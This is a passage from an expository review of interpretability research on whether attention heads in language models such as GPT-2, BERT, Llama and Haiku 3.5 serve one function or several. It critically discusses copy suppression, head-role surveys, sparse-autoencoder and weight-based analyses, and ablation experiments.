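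The simplest of the three behaviours has an unexpected limit. When Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. They have no explanation for this. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and in individual examples, the features behind the head's attention were "current token is 1" and the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would handle all of these years. Someone who tested the head only on years in the 1990s could wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with years.

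### Heads with one broad function

Luger and colleagues also examined the answer-selection head, which researchers had found while studying how Haiku 3.5 answers multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the head attends to the correct option and copies its label, such as "B". But none of the ordinary passages that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. In one of these passages, the model was running a function that classifies the sentiment of a text, and in another it was following a dialogue between two speakers.

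So far this resembles the line-width head. But PCA gave one continuous cloud with no clusters, and the head's OV circuit copied content from the attended token in every case. In each example, the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a point where the model was about to produce that content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, identifying what the model is about to mention to help it repeat earlier context, and that choosing an answer is one case of this. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet state the function precisely enough to test it across a dataset.

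The evidence for one broad function is much stronger for L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already labelled it a "negative name mover" because it lowers the score of the correct answer, "John", in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave the milk to". Its other label, "anti-induction head", is used for heads that lower the score of the token an induction head would raise on repeated random tokens. It seemed strange that training would produce a head that lowers the scores of correct answers.

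McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained both labels with one mechanism. Earlier layers often predict that a word in the text will appear again. L10H7 detects this, attends to the earlier occurrence of the word, and lowers its score. This usually helps on ordinary text. In an accompanying post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing give the example "All's fair in love and war", where the model predicts "love and love" without L10H7. On the two artificial tasks, the repeated word is the right answer, so the same behaviour looks like a mistake. L10H7 scored highest of all heads in GPT-2 small on both tasks.

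McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first took the 5% of predictions in a large web-text dataset where the head had the greatest effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions: a word from the context was already among the model's ten most likely continuations, that word was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens the head lowered most.

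Next, they examined the head's weights across the model's whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token puts that same token among the ten whose scores the OV circuit lowers most. In 95.7% of cases, the QK circuit gives its highest attention score to the token the model is predicting. Both figures assume that each position carries information about only one token, which is not quite how the head operates in practice.

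Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They kept only the attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own score. The measure was

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

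Here *D* is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from their normal values. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is its value when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated, and $D_{\text{kept}}$ is its value when copy suppression is kept and the rest of the direct effect is ablated. If copy suppression were all the head did, $D_{\text{kept}}$ would be zero and the measure would be 100%. The measure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the one per cent of predictions that ablating the head changed most.

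The other 23.1% could come from a secondary function, or from copy suppression that the simplified version doesn't capture. The figure isn't directly comparable with the successor head's 38.2%, because Gould and colleagues categorised examples by behaviour, while McDougall and colleagues tested how well a single mechanism could replace the head.

Removing a head with one function can still affect many capabilities. L10H7 could help with text on any subject where earlier layers wrongly repeat a word. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head's direct effect alone changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident in its predictions to underconfident. An experimenter who measured only confidence might have added the label "calibration head". McDougall and colleagues note that the change in confidence may instead be a by-product of suppressing copies.

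### Two functions or one poor description

An online debate about induction heads addressed the difference between these cases. One side argued that the strict induction rule explains only a small part of what these heads do on ordinary text. A participant on the other side replied that a wrong description doesn't prove that a head has several functions. If a neuron thought to respond to golden retrievers turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, it still has one function, and only the description was wrong. The participant argued that the same is true of induction heads, but accepted that an induction head may have weaker secondary functions and said that this is hard to distinguish from having only one.

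Luger and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. One head in Haiku 3.5 attended from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so the strict rule can't explain this. The head matched a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after an earlier "ee" sound. It then copied the line break, so it follows the induction rule except that it matches sounds instead of tokens.

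A better description of a head can show that two apparent functions are really one. But we can always write a description vague enough to cover everything, such as "attends to useful tokens", so we need evidence from the head itself. Luger and colleagues get this evidence by comparing features after the head has processed them.

To calculate an attention score, the head multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the earlier token's vector by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two, so the matrix $W_{QK}$ used above is $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Both matrices compress the residual stream to the width of the head. Two features *b* and *c* can therefore be perpendicular in the residual stream and still produce the same key. If $W_K d_b = W_K d_c$, then for every feature *a* at the current token,

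$$d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b = d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c$$

The head can't distinguish the two features when it chooses where to attend. Here is an invented example with three perpendicular features:

| Feature | Key after multiplying by $W_K$ | Cosine similarity to the first key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a multiple-choice question | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Sentiment label to be repeated | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 |
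| First digit of a year | (0, 1) | 0 |

All three had zero similarity to each other in the residual stream. Afterwards, the first two were nearly the same for this head, which suggests one function, while the third remained distinct.

Luger and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the answer-selection head. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and found that the features that ended up closest to it were others for relevant content, not limited to multiple-choice questions. Most of these had been nearly perpendicular to it before the multiplication. They got the same result on the query side. When they did this for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. So the answer-selection head merges different situations into one, while the line-width head keeps years separate from its other inputs.

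This comparison covers only how a head's attention is determined. Two functions could share an attention pattern but differ in what they copy, as with two factors that have the same eigenvalue, so we also have to check that the OV circuit does the same thing each time. It did in the examples from the answer-selection head. Researchers could also test the overlap on new inputs. The feature for a multiple-choice question and the one for a sentiment label never appear together in ordinary text. If the head can't distinguish them, swapping one for the other should leave its attention nearly unchanged.

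Also, other models may not use a "correct answer" feature for these questions. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post based on tests of Llama 3 models, argues that these models use a different mechanism. The post acknowledges that a model might still use such a feature in some cases, and that two mechanisms running through the same heads would look identical in the tests.

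For another head in Haiku 3.5, the same methods gave no clear answer. It attends between places and people, and seems to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights are consistent with this. A country and its own cities have similar vectors in the residual stream (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the weights turn them into queries and keys that point in opposing directions (−0.47).

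The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a strength of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so the match made sense, but a reader couldn't tell this from the words alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08. Other examples involved no places, or only places from a single region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does, but can't say whether the rest is the same function or another one.

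### How researchers chose these heads

None of these heads was a random choice. Researchers noticed L12H0 because it increments, and L10H7 because it lowered correct answers on well-known tasks. Head 1.4 had already shown two behaviours in a single prompt. Luger and colleagues say they picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. It is also in an early layer, where attention patterns are easier to interpret from the tokens than in the middle of the model.

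These cases show that both kinds of head exist, but not how common either is. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. If researchers choose heads whose functions are easy to tell apart, typical heads will probably be harder to describe than the line-width head, and harder to edit without side effects.

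## Surveys of every head in a model

To find out how common multi-purpose heads are, researchers have to examine every head in a model, including those that have drawn no attention. A model has too many heads to study each one closely, so researchers run a quick test on hundreds or thousands of them. The tests differ in what they count as a function, and estimates of the share of multi-purpose heads range from about 10% to 90%.

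### Testing BERT heads for several roles

Early surveys usually gave each head a single role, so they had no way of finding multi-purpose heads. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested BERT's 144 heads for each role separately, which allowed a head to hold several. They used four roles:

- **Local:** the head attends to tokens close to the current one, for example within two places on either side (BERT can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones).
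- **Syntactic:** it attends to words that are grammatically related to the current word, such as the verb of which it is the subject.
- **Block:** it attends to tokens in the same sentence.
- **Delimiter:** it attends to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each sentence.

Each role picks out a set of tokens that the head ought to attend to. The score compares the average attention per token in that set with the average per token in the whole input. Because attention sums to one, this simplifies to

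$$\text{bias} = \frac{A/s}{1/n} = \frac{A\,n}{s}$$

Here *A* is the share of attention that goes to the set, *s* is the number of tokens in the set, and *n* is the length of the input. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. If a head puts 80% of its attention on five neighbouring tokens in a 20-token input, it scores 0.8 × 20 / 5 = 3.2.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of four language tasks, then calculated this score on 1,000 inputs from each. A head received a role if a statistical test showed that its mean score was above 3 (p < 0.05). They used a test because scores varied widely between inputs, and a few extreme values could push a simple average over the threshold.

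The threshold is less strict for long inputs. In a 100-token input, a head exceeds it by putting just over 15% of its attention on five neighbours, or just over 6% on two delimiters. A head can therefore qualify for several roles at once while most of its attention goes to other tokens.

By this standard, many heads had several roles, and on average only 9.37% had none. When the researchers divided the four roles into nine finer ones, a head in layer 7 had eight of them on one task. The share of syntactic heads that were also local heads ranged from 42.1% to 88.8% across the four tasks and averaged 70.9%.

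Even unrelated roles will overlap somewhat by chance. If *a* of a model's *N* heads have one role and *b* have another, and the roles are independent, each of the *a* heads has a probability of *b*/*N* of also having the second role, so we should expect *ab*/*N* heads to have both. This matters most for the delimiter role, which an average of 73.43% of heads had, or about 106 of the 144. If 40 heads were syntactic (an invented number), we would expect 40 × 106 / 144, or about 29, to be delimiter heads too. An overlap of 73% with the delimiter role is therefore no evidence of a connection.

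Attending to a delimiter may not be a function. Pande and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that heads attend to the sentence-end marker when their function doesn't apply to the input, much as induction heads attend to the first token.

The overlap between local and syntactic heads is systematic, since a head's scores for the two roles were strongly correlated on all four tasks (between 0.73 and 0.85). But these heads probably don't have two functions. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so a head that always attends to a neighbour will pass both tests. Consistent with this, heads for the subject relation often attended to the next token and heads for the object relation to the previous one, which matches English word order. The 70.9% therefore mostly measures how often two descriptions fit the same attention pattern. Pande and colleagues didn't ablate the heads,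 so their survey can't show whether BERT uses any of these roles.

### Ten features for every head in GPT-2 small

The 90% estimate for GPT-2 small comes from a survey of head outputs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of the model's 12 layers. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. In another small model, the researchers found a feature that is active when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text.

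They trained each SAE on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, placed end to end before the output matrix mixes them. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so a feature's direction has 768 numbers, which divide into 12 slices. If $d_{f,k}$ is the slice of feature *f* that belongs to head *k*, the head's share of the feature is

$$\text{share}_{f,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{f,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{f,j} \rVert}$$

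For example, if a feature has slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in three heads and zero in the rest, the first head's share is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares. Krzyzanowski inspected them by hand, looking at the text where each feature was most active, the earlier tokens it drew on, and the next tokens it made more likely. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. In the other 130 (90.3%), the features seemed unrelated, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks.

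The researchers checked one of the 130 heads without using an SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. The researchers wrote a dataset for each task and ablated the 12 heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both datasets, removing head 10.2 increased the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that head 10.2 contributes to both tasks, but the researchers did not check the other 129 heads this way.

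The exact figure depends on how finely the annotator divided functions. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic or context of a passage and favoured words that suit it. The annotator counted the head as multi-purpose because some of the contexts were unrelated, although "favour words that suit the context" could be a single function. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest. Counting these as single-purpose, along with the original 14, would reduce the multi-purpose share to 85%. Of the remaining 122 heads, only four had features that fell clearly into two groups, and the other 118 had a more mixed set. Reclassifying a few borderline heads would therefore not change the conclusion that most heads are multi-purpose by this test.

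A more serious problem is that a survey of output features could count one function as several. A head such as the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may write an option's label in one text and a sentiment in another while following one rule. Kissane and colleagues could still recognise induction heads, because features such as "'board' comes next" have a familiar form. An unfamiliar general rule would be easier to miss, especially as they didn't examine the QK circuits that determine where heads attend.

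Finer divisions can also reveal differences between heads that share a label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Their features suggested that head 5.1 mainly works when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, while head 5.5 needs only one. To test this, the researchers changed a token in real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. These could be counted as two functions or as two versions of one, depending on how detailed the description is meant to be.

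Examining only ten features per head can also make a head with two functions look as if it has one. Suppose 90% of a head's features serve one function and 10% serve another. If its top ten were a random sample, they would all belong to the first function with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Some of the 14 single-function candidates may therefore have a second function among their lower-ranked features. Kissane and colleagues say that their method can't prove that a head has only one function.

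The survey also relied heavily on one person's judgement and on imperfect SAEs. The researchers sampled 30 features from each layer and could interpret between 60% and 97% of them. The method selects features that belong mostly to one head, so it misses functions that several heads carry out together. The model dates from 2019, and some later models have thousands of heads. With more heads, training might give more functions a head of their own.

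### Reading relations from the weights

Reading a head's functions from its weights avoids having to choose texts on which to test it, and it is cheap enough to use on larger models. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, do this with a method called MAPS. It asks which tokens a head would favour if it attended fully to a given token. For a source token *s* and a target token *t*, the score is

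$$M_{ts} = u_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the vector that represents *s* at the model's input, and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the score of *t* at the output. In most of the models, the researchers first passed $e_s$ through the first MLP, which brought it closer to what later heads receive.

They then wrote lists of token pairs for 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (a year and the next year), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (an adjective and its comparative) and translation. They counted a head as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the pair's second token was among the tokens the head favours most. For most relations, these were the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 in Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. The list for GPT-2 XL contains 43 countries, so a head that favours the right capital for seven of them counts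 as implementing the country-to-capital relation.

Random weights rarely pass this test, although it sounds lenient. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones of similar size and spread, only five passed, and none passed in the other five models.

Many heads implemented relations from more than one category:

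| Model | Share of classified heads with relations from several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

These shares are much lower than 90%, but they don't contradict the survey of GPT-2 small. They leave out every head that matched none of the 20 relations (950 heads in GPT-2 XL). MAPS can't detect functions that depend on position or on where the head attends, so it would miss all three behaviours of the line-width head. It also counts relations from the same category only once. A head that favours both a country's capital and its language counts as having only one category, as does a head that copies names and gives the next year.

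The surveys may also overcount the functions of some heads. A head that copies the attended token also tends to favour tokens with similar vectors. If the attended token is a country, these could include its capital, and the head would then pass the capital test without having a separate function for capitals. The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because random matrices don't copy. Elhelo and Geva found that many heads in GPT-2 medium known as name copiers also matched countries to capitals, countries to languages and years to the next year. Some of these matches may be side effects of copying.

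The weights show what a head can write, but not how often it does so. In GPT-2 small, the weights of head 8.11 favoured the right name for 88% of the names in the name-copying list. The head's actual output favoured the right name for only 23% when the model read "This is a document about" followed by a name, but for 92% after two examples of a name followed by the same name. An experimenter who used only the first prompt would have missed most of this function.

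The share of multi-category heads generally falls with model size, which could mean that heads specialise more in models that have more of them. But the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same share, 11%, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that this may be because groups of heads in Llama models share some of their weights. The 70B model, from 2024, is the largest they examined, with 5,120 heads. But 20 relations are too few to compare its share with the GPT-2 small figure.

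Elhelo and Geva also looked for functions without using a fixed list. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they selected the 30 tokens on which its OV circuit acts most strongly, listed the five tokens it favours for each, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe the pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. One head in Pythia 6.9B, for example, turns "week" into "month" and "month" into "year". When people checked a sample, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. This method can reveal functions that nobody thought to test, but it isn't suited to counting multi-purpose heads, because they asked GPT-4o for a one-sentence description of the clearest patterns.

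### Removing the heads that MAPS found

To test whether the models use these relations, Elhelo and Geva zeroed the highest-scoring heads for one relation and measured accuracy on questions that require it. They zeroed the heads only at the last position of the prompt and stopped early if accuracy reached zero. They compared this with the effect of zeroing the same number of random heads, and also measured accuracy on control tasks that use other relations. The table shows some of their results. The number in brackets is how many of the removed heads passed the 15% threshold.

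| Model and relation | Heads removed | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, random heads removed | Control accuracy (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 38 (38) | 0.88 → 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 (1) |
| GPT-2 XL, year to next year | 54 (47) | 0.53 → 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.45 (1) |
| GPT-2 XL, object to superclass | 99 (17) | 0.71 → 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.41 (1) |
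| Pythia 12B, country to language | 94 (30) | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.89 (2) |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 (28) | 0.91 → 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, word to first letter | 150 (15) | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.67 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 (12) | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.92 (5) |

Removing 38 capital heads from GPT-2 XL eliminated the target ability without harming the control task. Removing the object-to-superclass heads, which link words such as "tiger" and "animal", was much less selective, lowering accuracy by 39 points on the target task and 30 on the control. Removing 99 random heads lowered target accuracy by one point, so the damage to the target came from the choice of heads. Elhelo and Geva don't report how random removal affected the control task, so we can't make the same comparison there.

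Only 17 of the 99 superclass heads had passed the threshold. The other 82 had matched a few pairs at most, and the experiment removed them because their scores were above zero. Some of the damage to the control tasks may come from removing heads that shouldn't have been labeled superclass heads. But removing many low-scoring heads doesn't always cause off-target damage. In Pythia 12B, 64 of the 94 heads removed for country-to-language were below the threshold, and removing them didn't hurt performance on the control tasks.

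The control results probably make the heads look more selective than they are. Elhelo and Geva used a control task only if fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads also implemented the control relation, which excluded the tasks most likely to lose accuracy. The model's normal accuracy on the control also had to be within 20 points of its accuracy on the target. For three of the ten relations tested in GPT-2 XL, no control task met both conditions. When a relation had several controls, the table gives their average, which can hide a large loss on one of them.

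In the last row, by contrast, removing 154 heads for noun-to-pronoun had no effect on Llama 3.1 70B, even though some of them encode the relation in their weights. Other heads or MLPs may perform the same function, so the model may not need a head for the function that a survey finds in that head's weights.

### "General-purpose" heads in translation

The heads in these surveys can have several functions and still be highly specialised in each. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (September 2026) looked for heads that help in many situations. It covers two sizes of EuroLLM and small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

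The test sentences depend on an earlier part of the text. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model has to use the grammatical gender of the noun "it" refers to. The model passes if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions in which one word is wrong. The researchers then forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as that noun, and measured whether accuracy improved. Testing every combination of head and word relation would have taken too long, so they used gradients to predict which combinations would help and tested the top 3% for most tasks.

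Each model had at least one "general-purpose" head that helped across word relations, languages and grammatical problems. In the smaller EuroLLM, making head 6 in layer 18 attend to the relevant German noun raised accuracy on pronouns from about 83% to about 86%. The researchers suggest that the output these heads write into the residual stream has a shared component that is useful in several tasks. If so, these heads may have one broad function, such as passing on grammatical information about the attended word, rather than several separate functions.

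The intervention also shows only that a head could help if it attended to the right word, not that it normally does. The study distinguishes three ways of defining a head's function: the head attends to a relation, the model gets worse when the head stops attending to it, or the model gets better when the head attends to it more. These definitions can give different answers. Some heads already attended strongly to a relevant word, yet increasing or reducing that attention made no significant difference, perhaps because other heads supply the same information. The number of heads that two tasks share also depends on the definition. For tasks involving grammatical gender, different languages shared many heads when function was defined by attention, but far fewer when it was defined by improvement in accuracy.

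### Heads with a narrow subject

Other researchers emphasise how specialised heads are. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on trivia questions and averaged each head's output over the tokens in each question. For each head, an algorithm then found the vocabulary token whose direction best matched these averages across all the questions, subtracted its contribution, and repeated the search on what was left. The first five tokens for head 14 in layer 25 were December, July, April, October and February. For head 27 in layer 18, they were COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton.

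To find heads for a particular subject, Basile and colleagues limited the search to a list of related words and ranked heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words could explain. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing a head that adds a vector *h* to the residual stream changes the stream by −2*h*, twice the change from zeroing it. Reversing eight heads, less than 1% of the total, noticeably reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions whose answer is a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more gradually.

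This evidence is compatible with the survey of GPT-2 small. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so if one in ten had a single function, there would be about 100 such heads. Basile and colleagues searched all the heads for the best matches to each subject and selected at most 32. Their method also describes what a head writes on only one dataset, so a head that writes month names on trivia questions could have another function on computer code.

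They repeated the experiment with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which can also process images, and selected 16 heads for each of six image-classification tasks. Two sets of digit images had 13 of their 16 heads in common. Since this model also has 1,024 heads, the expected overlap by chance is 16 × 16 / 1,024, or 0.25 heads. Heads for related subjects may be concentrated in the same layers, which would increase the overlap expected by chance, but hardly enough to explain 13 shared heads.

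The researchers then reversed the heads chosen for one task and tested the model on the others. The table shows the remaining accuracy on four of the tasks, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.

| Heads chosen for | Digits | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
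| Textures (DTD) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Reversing the heads chosen for traffic signs almost eliminated traffic-sign recognition but left at least 83% of normal accuracy on the other tasks. Reversing the digit heads also damaged traffic-sign recognition, which Basile and colleagues attribute to the numbers on many signs. Those numbers can't easily explain why reversing the heads for satellite images and textures damaged it too. Reversing the texture heads lowered accuracy by only 6% of its normal level on textures but by 28% on traffic signs, although just two of these heads were among the 16 chosen for traffic signs. An experimenter who tested them only on textures would have concluded that they had little effect.

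## Removing the heads of one capability and testing another

Researchers can check whether the heads chosen for one capability matter for another by removing them and testing both capabilities. Basile and colleagues did this with image-classification tasks. Similar experiments on language models compare retrieval with factual recall, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, or one language with another.

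### Recall heads and retrieval heads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for heads that serve eight kinds of reasoning step. They took questions from five reasoning benchmarks and had GPT-4o split each one into simpler subquestions. Human annotators checked the results, and the final dataset, CogQA, contained 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. Each subquestion has one label: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making. One question is about the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount. Finding the normal price in the question counts as retrieval, and working out the discount counts as calculation. Knowledge recall covers facts that the question doesn't contain. The paper calls the labels "cognitive functions", but they describe what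 the whole model does, so they are capabilities rather than functions of a head.

While a model answered each subquestion, Ma and colleagues recorded every head's output on up to five important tokens of the answer. They trained one classifier to predict each subquestion's label from all the heads' outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right about 84% of the time on held-out data. For each label, they then ranked the heads by their estimated contribution to the classifier's score and kept those above the point where the contributions level off. The resulting lists range from 59 heads for calculation to 142 for logical reasoning. The eight lists have 828 entries and the model has 1,024 heads, so the lists either overlap or cover most of the model's heads.

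A head can be useful to a classifier because its output differs between kinds of question, even if the model doesn't need the head to answer them. Ma and colleagues therefore masked the heads by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, which is almost the same as zeroing them. They also tested knowledge recall with the retrieval heads masked, and vice versa. They measured accuracy and COMET, a score developed for judging translations. The table gives the results, with COMET in brackets.

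| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval questions | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.71 (90.83) | 83.84 (87.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.24 (44.96) | 33.33 (72.05) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.29 (86.79) | 38.38 (56.93) |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29 (92.81) | 53.54 (89.90) |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24 (59.19) | 57.58 (79.26) |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18 (83.31) | 30.30 (64.81) |

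In Qwen3-8B, masking either set of heads mainly lowered accuracy on that set's own task. Compared with masking random heads, masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 37 points on retrieval questions and slightly raised it on recall questions. Masking the recall heads lowered accuracy by 23 points on recall and by 4 on retrieval.

This pattern is called a *double dissociation*, a term from the study of brain injuries, where one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. For attention heads, it means that removing the A heads harms A more than removing the B heads does, and that the reverse holds for B. A result in only one direction is weaker evidence, because A may be more fragile than B, so that it is harmed more whichever important heads we remove. The digit and satellite-image heads of Basile and colleagues also form a double dissociation.

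The accuracy results for Llama 3.1 8B don't meet this standard. Masking the recall heads lowered accuracy on recall questions by 45 points, but masking the retrieval heads lowered it by 51. Both sets still have positive selectivity (36 for the recall heads and 26 for the retrieval heads), because masking each set hurt its own capability more than the other. But an experimenter who wanted to stop the model from recalling facts would have done slightly better by masking the retrieval heads. Ma and colleagues summarise the table as showing that masking the matching heads causes a significantly larger drop than masking others, which is true of seven of the eight comparisons but not of this one.

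The COMET scores on recall questions reverse the order, falling to 56.93 with the recall heads masked but only to 72.05 with the retrieval heads masked. The two measures can disagree because accuracy counts how many answers changed by more than a fixed amount, while COMET also reflects how far they changed. The gap in accuracy is also small, and the paper gives no error bars. All the accuracy figures for recall questions would fit a test set of 99 questions, and the difference between 38.38 and 33.33 would then be five questions.

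Ma and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers that masking left unaffected, not the share that were correct. They counted an answer as unaffected if its wording or meaning was similar enough to the answer the model gave before masking. A wrong answer therefore counts as a success if it stays the same, and can count as a failure if masking corrects it. The measure may also count harmless rewording as a failure. Masking random heads changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's answers to recall questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80% of calculation answers were unaffected by masking the calculation heads, compared with 70% when random heads were masked.

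The paper also doesn't state how many heads were in each set for this comparison. If Ma and colleagues used their full lists, they masked 118 retrieval heads and 105 recall heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 115 retrieval heads and 119 recall heads in Qwen3-8B. The 13 extra retrieval heads could account for some of the additional damage in Llama.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one function per head, although a head may have several. If the lists were independent, we would expect about 12 heads (118 × 105 / 1,024) to be on both. The damage to recall could come from shared heads, from retrieval heads with a second function, or from a step that both capabilities need. Repeating the test while leaving the shared heads in place would at least rule out the first explanation.

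Only one example supports the claim that other capabilities survive when a model's calculation heads are masked. The model, asked to solve two simultaneous equations, still wrote fluently and chose a sensible method, but it calculated 4 × 27 as 100. Ma and colleagues conclude that retrieval and language remain largely unaffected. They measured the effect on mathematics itself using 100 school-level problems, and the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly fell from 82% to 38%.

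### When an early step fails

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues kept one set of heads masked while Llama 3.1 8B worked through a whole chain of subquestions, and passed its earlier answers on to the later steps. With the retrieval heads masked, accuracy fell to zero on calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. Masking the recall heads also reduced decision-making accuracy to zero, but masking the syntactic heads left it at 100%.

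The paper treats this as evidence of a hierarchy in which higher capabilities depend on lower ones. The experiment shows that a failed retrieval step ruins the steps after it, but not that the retrieval heads help with calculation. If the model can't find the $80 in the newspaper question, it will take 45% of some other number, and its answer will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. Masking the same heads while supplying the correct earlier answers would show whether those heads also help with calculation. Some samples also appear to be small, because figures such as 57.14% and 76.92% are what 4 out of 7 and 10 out of 13 would give.

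Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) improve on several of these points in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, a follow-up on models that process both images and text. They built a larger dataset with 5,744 subquestions and eight labels, including recognising basic visual features, recalling visual knowledge and recalling knowledge without visual input. They trained a separate probe for each head and label, so one head could score well on several labels. They then masked the highest-scoring 10% of heads for each label, which made the sets equal in size, and had another language model judge whether the answers were correct.

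Masking a random 10% of heads had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but masking its mathematics heads reduced the share of correct maths answers from about 66% to zero. Jiang and colleagues also masked heads labelled for one function and tested another, for example masking language-recall heads and testing visual recall. Masking the heads that matched the tested function reduced performance significantly more than masking unrelated ones. They also report that a single head may support several functions, or both images and text. A model that can no longer write a coherent answer would also score zero on mathematics, so the zero score alone does not show that masking removed only mathematical ability.

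### Retrieval heads and chain-of-thought reasoning

Most researchers use "retrieval head" for heads found by a different method, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. They insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question about that sentence. A head gains a point each time the model writes a word from the needle while the head attends most strongly to that same word in the text. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues recount in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) that masking the top 50 of these heads lowered performance by up to 50% on tasks that need chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. So heads identified by how they find facts in long documents were also needed for reasoning, probably because the model has to look back at the question and its own earlier steps.

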